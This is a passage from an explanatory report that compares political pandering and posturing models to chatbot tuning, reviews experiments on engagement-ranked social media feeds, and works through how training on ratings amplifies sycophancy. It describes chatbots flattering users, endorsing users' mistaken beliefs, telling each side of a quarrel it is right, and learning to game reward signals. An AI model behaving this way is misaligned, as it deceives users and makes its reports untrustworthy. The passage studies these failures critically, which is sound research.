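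If politicians care more about keeping the job than about getting their way on the current decision, and voters learn nothing about results before the election, every politician picks the popular policy. If the popular policy is right 70% of the time and 80% of officials share the public's interests, the public can expect 1.4 right decisions out of two from referendums, 1.6 from judges and 1.5 from politicians. Under these conditions, politicians are never the best choice. They make the same first decision a referendum would, and because they all choose the same policy, voters can't tell which officials share their interests before the second.

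Faster feedback changes this, even when politicians are just as keen to keep their jobs. Suppose they value keeping the job twice as much as getting their way now. All politicians may pander if voters have less than a 25% chance of learning the result before the election, but if the chance is above 50%, they all pick the right policy, even those who personally want the other one. Maskin and Tirole call the second case "forward-looking pandering", because politicians are trying to please voters who will know how things turned out.

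Slow feedback also affects whether officials look for the right answer. If finding it takes effort, politicians are less willing than judges to try, because the answer is worth less to someone who may lose the job by acting on it. Politicians have more reason to spend money on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials whom voters can't remove are most useful when the public knows little about an issue, the right answer is hard to find and results are slow to appear. They add that judges may protect minorities better than elected officials do.

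A drawback of insulating officials from voters is that a judge with bad aims stays in office. It also isn't always clear which decisions are better. Maskin and Tirole cite a finding that American consumers pay less for electricity in states that elect their utility regulators. Prices alone don't show whether elected regulators are better at standing up to power companies or are holding prices too low to pay for maintenance.

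### Measured and unmeasured work

Officials also choose how to spend their time, and they can choose badly without ever taking a wrong position. The starting point for this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper about paying workers who have several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. An hour of test practice then earns the teacher more, while an hour spent teaching pupils to argue or explore a subject earns nothing extra. Teachers have limited hours, so test practice replaces other teaching, and scores can rise while pupils' education gets worse.

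Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do better by paying a fixed wage, even when good objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The result depends on whether the tasks compete for the same time. If reading novels improved test scores as well as curiosity, paying for test scores would do less damage. It also depends on whether teachers will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, as many do.

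Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden, in *Elections and Divisiveness* (2017), apply the idea to politicians. In their model, an official divides limited time between a divisive issue and one where everybody wants the same thing. They mostly consider the case where all voters think the shared issue matters more. But only work on the divisive issue reveals whose side the official is on, and voters want someone who agrees with them in case that issue becomes important later. The official therefore spends too much time on the divisive issue, which Ash and colleagues call posturing.

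If officials want to stay in office badly enough, they all posture, and voters can't learn anything about them because they all behave alike. All voters lose, including those who agree with the officials on the divisive issue, because the more important issue gets neglected. Yet officials take only positions that the majority supports, so their voting records would show nothing wrong. It can help if voters see only the results and not how officials spent their time, because officials then gain less by making a show of effort.

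Ash and colleagues tested the idea on speeches by 331 US senators from 1973 to 2012. They scored 3,000 phrases for divisiveness, based on how unevenly the two parties used them. "Partial birth abortion" scored high, while "federal highway administration" scored low. A third of Senate seats come up for election every two years. Each time a senator moved two years closer to an election, the divisiveness of their speech rose by an average of 5.56%, and it fell again after re-election.

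The effect is small, at less than a tenth of the typical variation in senators' scores. But senators can't choose their election dates, so this is unusually good evidence that elections cause the change. It is weaker evidence that senators neglect what matters, because the list of phrases that divide the parties includes some about important problems, such as "prescription drug cost."

The House results are less clear. Ash and colleagues studied 649 members from 1991 to 2002, measuring coverage as Snyder and Strömberg had, by the overlap between newspaper markets and districts. When they compared the same member over time, a 1% increase in this overlap was associated with about 0.06% more divisive speech. Most comparisons between different members were not statistically significant. Snyder and Strömberg found that greater coverage made representatives do more for their districts. Both findings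 can be true, because attention may make officials work harder while also shifting some of that work towards display.

### From officials to chatbots

Each part of these models has a counterpart in the way companies tune chatbots:

| In politics | In a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The official | The language model that a company is tuning |
| The voter | The user who reacts, or a reward model that predicts the reaction |
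| The popular policy | The answer that the user already favours |
| The official's private information | What the model's training and the facts in the conversation indicate |
| Re-election | A high score in training, or winning an A/B test |
| The chance that voters learn the result in time | The chance that the user knows whether the answer was good before reacting to it |
| How much the official wants to stay in office | The weight on users' reactions compared with scores for correctness |
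| The challenger | Another possible reply, another version or a rival product |

A senator has to please one electorate, but a chatbot's users have different opinions, and it can agree with a socialist in one conversation and a libertarian in the next. If a chatbot panders, its answer to the same question should therefore change depending on who asks.

Voters in the pandering model are also more suspicious than most people who rate chatbots. They know that low-ability officials have a reason to pick the popular policy, so they give less credit for it, which limits pandering to 21% in the worked example. If voters always took the popular choice as a good sign, the low-ability official would always choose it, even against his own information, unless voters had at least a 79% chance of learning the result. Users who have learned to distrust flattery will restrain chatbots somewhat in the same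 way, but a reward model will do so only if it was trained on ratings from such users.

Six predictions follow.

1. Chatbots will agree with users most where errors surface late.

A programmer can test code in seconds, but someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good. Most people react to a reply at once, and the chance that they know the result of this kind of advice when they do is close to zero. Shotts describes the same pattern in politics on the Stanford business school's website. New leaders have time for the results of an unpopular decision to win people over, but leaders close to an election do not.

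Users may also be unable to tell whether the advice or something else caused a bad result. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, gives the example of Georgia, where voters blamed the government for a 2014 fall in the currency that it could do little to prevent. In Devdariani's model, a large enough outside shock removes the incentive to pander, because the official's choice can no longer affect the vote. Such shocks don't remove the incentive in chatbot training, which averages over a huge number of ratings, so good and bad luck largely cancel out while even a slight preference for agreement remains.

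The effect should be stronger when a user has stated a firm opinion. It may also persist when users could check an answer with a little effort, since they are more likely to check when the chatbot disagrees with them.

2. Effort will move from substance to display.

Users can see within seconds whether a reply is long, confident, warm and neatly laid out. It is harder for them to tell whether the chatbot overlooked an important fact or should have asked a question first. Training on their reactions should therefore improve the qualities they notice easily faster than the others. It should sometimes make the others worse, because a reply can only be so long and training can improve only so many things at once. Similarly, teachers who drill pupils for tests can neglect what the tests don't cover.

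Maskin and Tirole's point about opinion polls also applies to chatbots. A chatbot rewarded for agreeing has more to gain from working out what the user thinks than from working out the answer. But good presentation is also useful in itself, because a clear layout can make a correct answer easier to follow. To confirm the prediction, researchers would have to show that the substance of answers did not improve, or got worse, as their presentation improved.

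3. Use can rise without any benefit to users.

In the posturing model, officials keep winning elections by doing something that leaves every voter worse off. No official can stop alone, because voters would suspect that anyone who ignored the divisive issue was on the other side. Users could be in a similar position if every available chatbot had become more agreeable and less useful. They would still pick the one they liked best, and the company's measures of user attention and approval would rise.

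The prediction is only that use can rise without users benefiting more, as happened in the Bing experiment. In many cases, use and benefit will rise together. The prediction would be wrong if separate measures of users' welfare rose whenever use did.

4. The distortion will concentrate on the users who respond to it most.

Politicians have little reason to court people whose votes they can't change. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole model an official who spends public money on particular groups to show that she shares their concerns. Morelli and Van Weelden, in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, conclude that politicians are more likely to pander on divisive issues, because voters learn more from those issues about whose side a politician is on.

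Some users reward flattery by giving more thumbs up for praise or coming back more often because of it, while others react the same way to praise and criticism. If a chatbot can tell these users apart, from the conversation or from stored memories of earlier ones, it can learn to flatter the first group more. Its average flattery score could then look harmless even if a small group of users received far more flattery than everyone else. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, training will settle on an average level of flattery, and users who dislike flattery will get some of it too.

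5. Competition will strengthen the distortion.

In the pandering model, an unpopular choice is more dangerous for a politician with a close challenger than for one with a comfortable lead. Similarly, a company that dominates its market risks less by annoying users with a correct answer than one that is about to lose them. The evidence on presidents fits this model, since those of middling popularity followed public opinion most. But Ash and colleagues found that senators who had won their last election narrowly did not respond more strongly to an approaching election, and that in the House, the effect of news coverage was no different in close races.

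Some theory predicts the opposite of pandering. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn model two candidates who each have private information and compete by announcing policies. In one version, the candidates exaggerate whatever their private information suggests. Voters still do no better than if one politician without ideological aims had decided alone, and they do worse if both candidates have a chance of winning. A vote between two chatbot replies is a contest of this kind, so a bold answer could beat an agreeable one.

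The number of competitors may also matter, though this prediction has the weakest support of the six. In Maskin and Tirole's model, if many candidates promise only what they really favour, voters can find the right policy by seeing which one most candidates promise. If candidates will promise anything to win, competition produces pandering both before and after the election. Similarly, someone who asks several chatbots the same question might learn a lot if they agree, but much less if the companies had all tuned them on the same kind of ratings. Bruns and Himmler conclude that competition among news media doesn't lead to more information, and that entertainment can crowd out informative content.

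6. Insulating a chatbot from instant reactions will weaken the distortion, at some cost in responsiveness.

Judges don't need to pander, and a chatbot that isn't rewarded for a thumbs up isn't trained to seek one. But its makers would lose information that only real use provides, such as the language fault that Meta's engineers found in live traffic. Maskin and Tirole's conditions suggest that insulating a chatbot from user approval is most worthwhile for medical or legal advice, where users often know little, good answers are hard to find and mistakes may take years to appear. Ignoring users' reactions would make a chatbot worse at choosing the tone of a birthday message, because users already know what they want.

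### Where the comparison fails

Officials pander to keep their careers. Training on scores can make a language model behave the same way, though it has no career and doesn't need to want anything or foresee how a user will react. The predictions don't depend on motives, so this difference doesn't refute them. But it makes it harder to say whether a chatbot is pandering, because the term means giving people what they favour despite having information that points the other way.

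With chatbots, unlike presidents, researchers can get around much of this problem by asking the same question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without. If the chatbot answers correctly when the user gives no opinion and wrongly when the user gives a mistaken one, it had the information and gave an answer that contradicted it. If it is wrong both times, it probably lacked the information.

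Because a chatbot has no career, it also lacks a restraint on pandering. Maskin and Tirole assume that officials want to leave a legacy, which makes them less likely to pander on the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. In a chatbot's training, by contrast, a thumbs up for a reckless answer about medication counts the same as a thumbs up for a limerick, unless the developers weight them differently.

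Timing makes the pressure to pander even stronger. House members face election every two years, and voters then judge their whole record. By that time, some of the results of their decisions are known, and a few unpopular decisions may not matter much. Users react to a chatbot one reply at a time, often within seconds, so every reply is like a decision made just before an election. Scoring chatbots on whole conversations or on users' later opinions would make their position more like that of politicians.

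Chatbots also speak in private. If a senator promises opposite things to farmers and environmentalists, a reporter or a rival will probably notice. Simas and colleagues suggest that politicians have a reason to be accurate when other people can check their claims. But if two friends quarrel and each describes the argument to the same chatbot, it can tell both of them that they are right, and neither will find out unless they compare its answers. The political evidence therefore probably understates how much a chatbot's answers can vary with its audience. Chatbots are much easier to test than politicians, though, because anyone with access can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and see how the answers differ.

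Finally, voters in the models deal directly with an official, whereas chatbot users reward a company with money and attention, and the company decides how to train and select its chatbot. The company has a reputation and a future, even though the chatbot does not. If customers eventually notice that flattering advice has hurt them, and can easily leave, the company has a reason to sacrifice some approval now to keep them, much like Maskin and Tirole's forward-looking politicians. If customers never connect the harm with the advice, or find the product hard to give up, the company has much less reason to do so.

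Unlike officials in these models, the company also sets the terms on which its chatbot is judged. It can give more weight to correctness, wait longer before counting an answer as a success, or stop using a signal. A chatbot's flattery may therefore reflect the company's priorities as much as its users' preferences.

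## What happened when social media feeds were optimised for engagement?

Social media companies also choose which user reactions to tune their products for, and did so years before chatbots became popular. Facebook, Instagram and X (called Twitter until July 2023) each show users a feed, a stream of posts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most feeds now use a recommender system instead. This software chooses and orders the posts each user sees, and companies tune it mainly for engagement.

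### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system first predicts how the user will react to each post it could show. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system predicted ten reactions in April 2023. They included whether the user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists similar predictions, such as how likely the user is to scroll past. The system then combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In simplified form:

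score = (points for a like × chance of a like) + (points for a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The points matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30. A user has a 30% chance of liking a photo of a friend's baby and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a provocative post about immigration and a 4% chance of commenting on it, so the post scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25. The feed shows the provocative post first, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The formula also gives an angry comment as many points as a kind one.

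Companies can also use information other than engagement to rank posts. Meta asks some people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what others will find worthwhile. But few users answer surveys, and Milli and colleagues note that engagement is still the main target.

### Why people scroll for longer than they want to

Ranking by engagement assumes that people do what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

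In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective side can end the session only after a post without that appeal. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive side will waste.

Some invented numbers show what follows. A woman wants to see 10 posts on average. Each is worth 1.5 points to her, and the time it takes would be worth 1 point elsewhere. Posts beyond those she wants are worth nothing. If every post has an 80% chance of triggering the impulse to see another, she will see an average of 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 more posts after she has had enough. Compare that with a feed that is simply more interesting, so that she wants 14 posts:

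| | Posts she wants | Extra posts seen on impulse | Total posts seen | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting feed | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive feed | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both new feeds make her sessions 40% longer, but one removes most of her benefit. An A/B test that measured only session length would score them equally. If the company made the feed even more compulsive, so that she saw six extra posts, her net benefit would be −1 and she would stop opening the app. Her use would rise steadily and then fall to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

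In the model, someone who keeps coming back must be getting some net benefit, provided her reflective side controls the decision to open the app. But she would return to both of the new feeds in the table, so her visits wouldn't show which one was better for her.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so their result doesn't depend on greed. But a model can show only that engagement can rise without benefiting users. How often that happens depends on whether the posts mostly appeal to impulse or offer something users value.

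### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and the company never fully worked out why. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would promote interaction between friends and family over passive consumption of videos and articles. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked internal documents, reports that the company also wanted to stop the decline in engagement.

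Facebook measured success by a points system for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change worked by the company's measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of people using it each day mostly improved. However, many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

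Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest under the new system. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that nearly all white people supposedly say. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's data scientists shared Peretti's concern. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured.

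Political parties also adapted. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

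Officials in Congress respond to reporters and voters, whose tastes no company controls. In this case, a company in California had changed the reward by adjusting a few numbers, and its algorithm then ranked the parties' new posts. If the parties' account is right, that adjustment changed how politicians in Warsaw campaigned.

That account needs some caution, because it is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its attacks. The analyst Dominik Batorski confirmed part of it in a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). His firm's data suggested that a mix of positive and negative posts did well in Poland before 2018, and that negative posts were more likely to spread widely afterwards. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main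 page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. The evidence that the reward for negative posts grew is stronger than the evidence that Polish parties in general responded to it.

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. One was to stop boosting posts that the system expected to attract comments and shares as people reshared them. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests had shown that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced engagement. The company also reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from five points to zero by October 2020.

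### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Facebook documents don't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from the accounts people chose to follow. Milli and colleagues separated the two in an audit of Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

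The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by a moderate 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from one another). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left users feeling slightly worse about the other side. They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

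Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. Engagement therefore matched users' stated preferences reasonably well for most tweets, but poorly for political ones.

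One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so people may still choose to hear that they are right even when they choose deliberately.

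The small pool of tweets may partly explain this. Users may welcome polite disagreement, but there may have been little of it among the 20 tweets. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed contained far fewer attacks without showing users more from their own side.

### Switching the ranking off

Reactions to single tweets don't show whether a feed changes anyone's opinions. The largest experiments on this question took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential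 Election* (2023).

Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed did not measurably change their political knowledge, how polarised their views on political issues were, or their affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own.

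A parallel experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. These users clicked less and saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Again, their political attitudes did not measurably change. But they knew less about the news, because more reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Facebook's data scientists had blamed reshares for spreading misinformation, and these results suggest that reshares also spread accurate news.

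Meta worked with the academic researchers but could reject their designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the researchers had the final say on what they published. The samples were large enough that the experiments would probably have detected any big effect on opinions. The experiments are good evidence that a few months without engagement ranking does not make people noticeably less hostile to their opponents.

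### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, whichever they had used before, and 4,965 people completed the study. Changes are in percentage points:

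| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

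All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected which party people identified with, their affective polarisation or their well-being.

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, while posts by news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so they still saw the activists' posts. This may explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in opinions, since its participants had already spent years using algorithmic feeds.

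Another possible explanation is that people who deliberately choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using that feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for personality. The conservative shift may also be specific to X in 2023. It isn't evidence that ranking by engagement favours conservatives everywhere, because a company can build other preferences into its algorithm.

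### Removing only the hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some for the worse. Tech Policy Press argues that it is a poor alternative partly because it does nothing to restrain people who post constantly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) made a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and the extension moved posts that had at least four of them.

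One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number that people saw by 91%. A second experiment, with different participants, added more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The margins of error are wide, and the warming effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the less hostile feed, but this didn't last until the final survey.

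The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the version published in the journal Science in 2025 found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged slightly more with each post they saw. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking posts by engagement may therefore spread hostility on X partly by showing people more politics.

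*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used the same technique for much longer. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five alternative algorithms or to their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. One algorithm added news from credible sources with varied politics, and another promoted posts likely to bring opponents together. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X.

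These effects are small, and participants with the new feeds reported slightly more bad experiences on the platforms. The team found no change in well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Changing the feeds on both could have a larger effect.

### Why posts change more than opinions

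In these experiments, a new algorithm immediately changed what people saw, but their opinions changed slightly or not at all. The simplest explanation is that adults' political loyalties are stable and a feed is a small part of their lives. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, hostile political posts made up about 11% of an ordinary feed. Opinions about current events seem to change more easily than loyalties, which would explain why X's algorithm affected views on Ukraine but not party identification.

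The experiments also can't measure any effect ranking has on what publishers and politicians write, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives them no reason to write anything different. The Polish party said it had changed its posts because Facebook had changed the feed for everyone. A participant in the 2020 study who received a chronological feed would still have seen posts that people had written to succeed under the algorithm. Milli and colleagues say this limitation applies to both their own audit and the 2020 study.

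But this doesn't make the null results evidence of harm. Ranking could have a large or small effect on what people write, and no experiment on individual users can measure it. Facebook has argued that it isn't the main cause of polarisation, because polarisation isn't rising everywhere Facebook is popular. This is a reasonable reply to the strongest accusations, though it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

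### From choosing posts to writing replies

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted. When Facebook started rewarding comments, publishers and political parties had to notice the change and decide whether to write differently, and some were reluctant. Training a chatbot changes its replies directly, without anyone else having to adapt. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast supply of posts to a party host who can "bioengineer chips" to make guests eat more. The comparison fits a chatbot even better, because a chatbot can write something new for each user.

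The fault depends on which reaction the company rewards. Rewarding comments led to more arguments on Facebook, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye when it was rewarded for hearts. Optimising a chatbot for user reactions won't necessarily make it angry. A provocative post gets comments because people argue with its author and with one another, but a user insulted by a chatbot will probably give it a thumbs down or leave.

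The most relevant evidence on approval signals is the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings of tweets. It left out attacks on users' own side but kept attacks on their opponents. A chatbot tuned to thumbs-up ratings could likewise be gentle with the user and harsh about the user's ex-husband or boss. The feed result supports the prediction that tuning for approval leads to pandering, although rating a stranger's tweet differs from rating a reply to one's own question.

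The null results are also relevant to chatbots. If a chatbot becomes more flattering, that alone doesn't show that its users have become more arrogant or worse informed. The feed experiments can't establish how large such effects would be, because a chatbot answers the user's own questions at length, whereas participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study scrolled past an average of 158 posts a day.

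Chatbots are easier to study than social media feeds in one respect, because giving someone a different chatbot immediately changes everything the chatbot writes for them. Researchers don't have to wait for publishers or politicians to adapt.

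## Why does training on people's reactions produce flattery and deception?

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time, because developers turn the raters' comparisons between replies into a reward and then train the chatbot to earn it.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user is convinced that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. A chatbot could agree, or it could correct the mistake. Developers show raters many such pairs of replies and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry rule, which Park also used to score speeches in Congress. The rule gives every reply a score, called its reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

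P(raters prefer the agreeing reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting equals ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2.

Training then adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

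The distance measures how much the chatbot's probabilities of giving different replies have changed, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that change. Without the penalty, the chatbot would drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates, as happened with Meta's twelfth character model.

This problem has an exact solution. The best chatbot multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The odds of agreeing rather than correcting therefore change as follows:

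new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

If the starting model agrees 40% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. With β at 0.1, training multiplies them by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which makes them roughly 5 to 1. The trained chatbot agrees about 83% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Training multiplies the odds by | Trained chatbot agrees |
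|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% of the time |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 97% |

The chatbot ends up far from 55% because training favours whichever reply has the higher reward, rather than matching the raters' split. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. Elections work similarly, in that a candidate with 55% of the vote gets the whole seat.

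The same arithmetic can favour honesty. If raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, this training would cut agreement from 40% to about 8%. The raters determine the direction of the change and β its size. Giving users' ratings more weight in the total reward has the same effect as lowering β for those ratings. This is relevant to OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025.

### When does training increase agreement?

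A real chatbot can agree or disagree in countless ways, and some earn much higher rewards than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a condition that covers all of them. When a user has expressed a mistaken view, training makes agreement more common exactly when:

E[e^(r/β) | the reply agrees] > E[e^(r/β) | the reply corrects]

Here r is a reply's reward, and E is an average over the replies that the starting model would give. In words, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, and agreement increases if that factor is larger, on average, for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value there means stronger training.)

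When β is large and training is gentle, the condition depends on whether agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average. When β is small, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing replies earn −0.2 and the most charming 1% earn 1. Corrections earn more on average, and with β at 1, training lowers agreement from 40% to 36%. With β at 0.1, training raises agreement to 99%, nearly all of it in the charming style, though a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

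Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the raters' choices. If training is gentle and the Bradley–Terry rule describes those choices well, whether agreement becomes more common depends on the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting reply, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still train a chatbot to be more honest. For example, suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% prefer an excellent correction in the tenth. The average is then about −0.11, and because it is negative, gentle training makes agreement less common.

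To find out how often real reward models score agreement above correction, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest.

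The team then tested whether these rewards predict what a chatbot does. They generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple alternative to training. The more replies they generated, the more often the chosen reply agreed with the user on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and the less often it agreed on the other questions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training, which don't exist in practice.

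Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that users' own ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent raters, though they have not tested this. Raters may mark down a correction because they share the mistake. This should be more likely when the person who asked the question also rates the reply, as with thumbs ratings, than when a company hires somebody else to rate it.

### What do raters reward?

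Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which analysed comparisons between replies that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same.

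Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Raters also favored truthful replies. Training on their choices therefore encourages a chatbot both to be right and to agree with the user, and these goals conflict only when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement to examine how often raters reward agreement with a user who is wrong. The study used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how agreeable each reply was, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check of 299 examples, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority human judgment 92% of the time.

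They applied this to three collections of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two replies to their own prompts. In Anthropic's collection, paid workers choose the reply they would find more helpful if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries choose among four replies.

| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in percentage points |
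|---|---|---|---|---|
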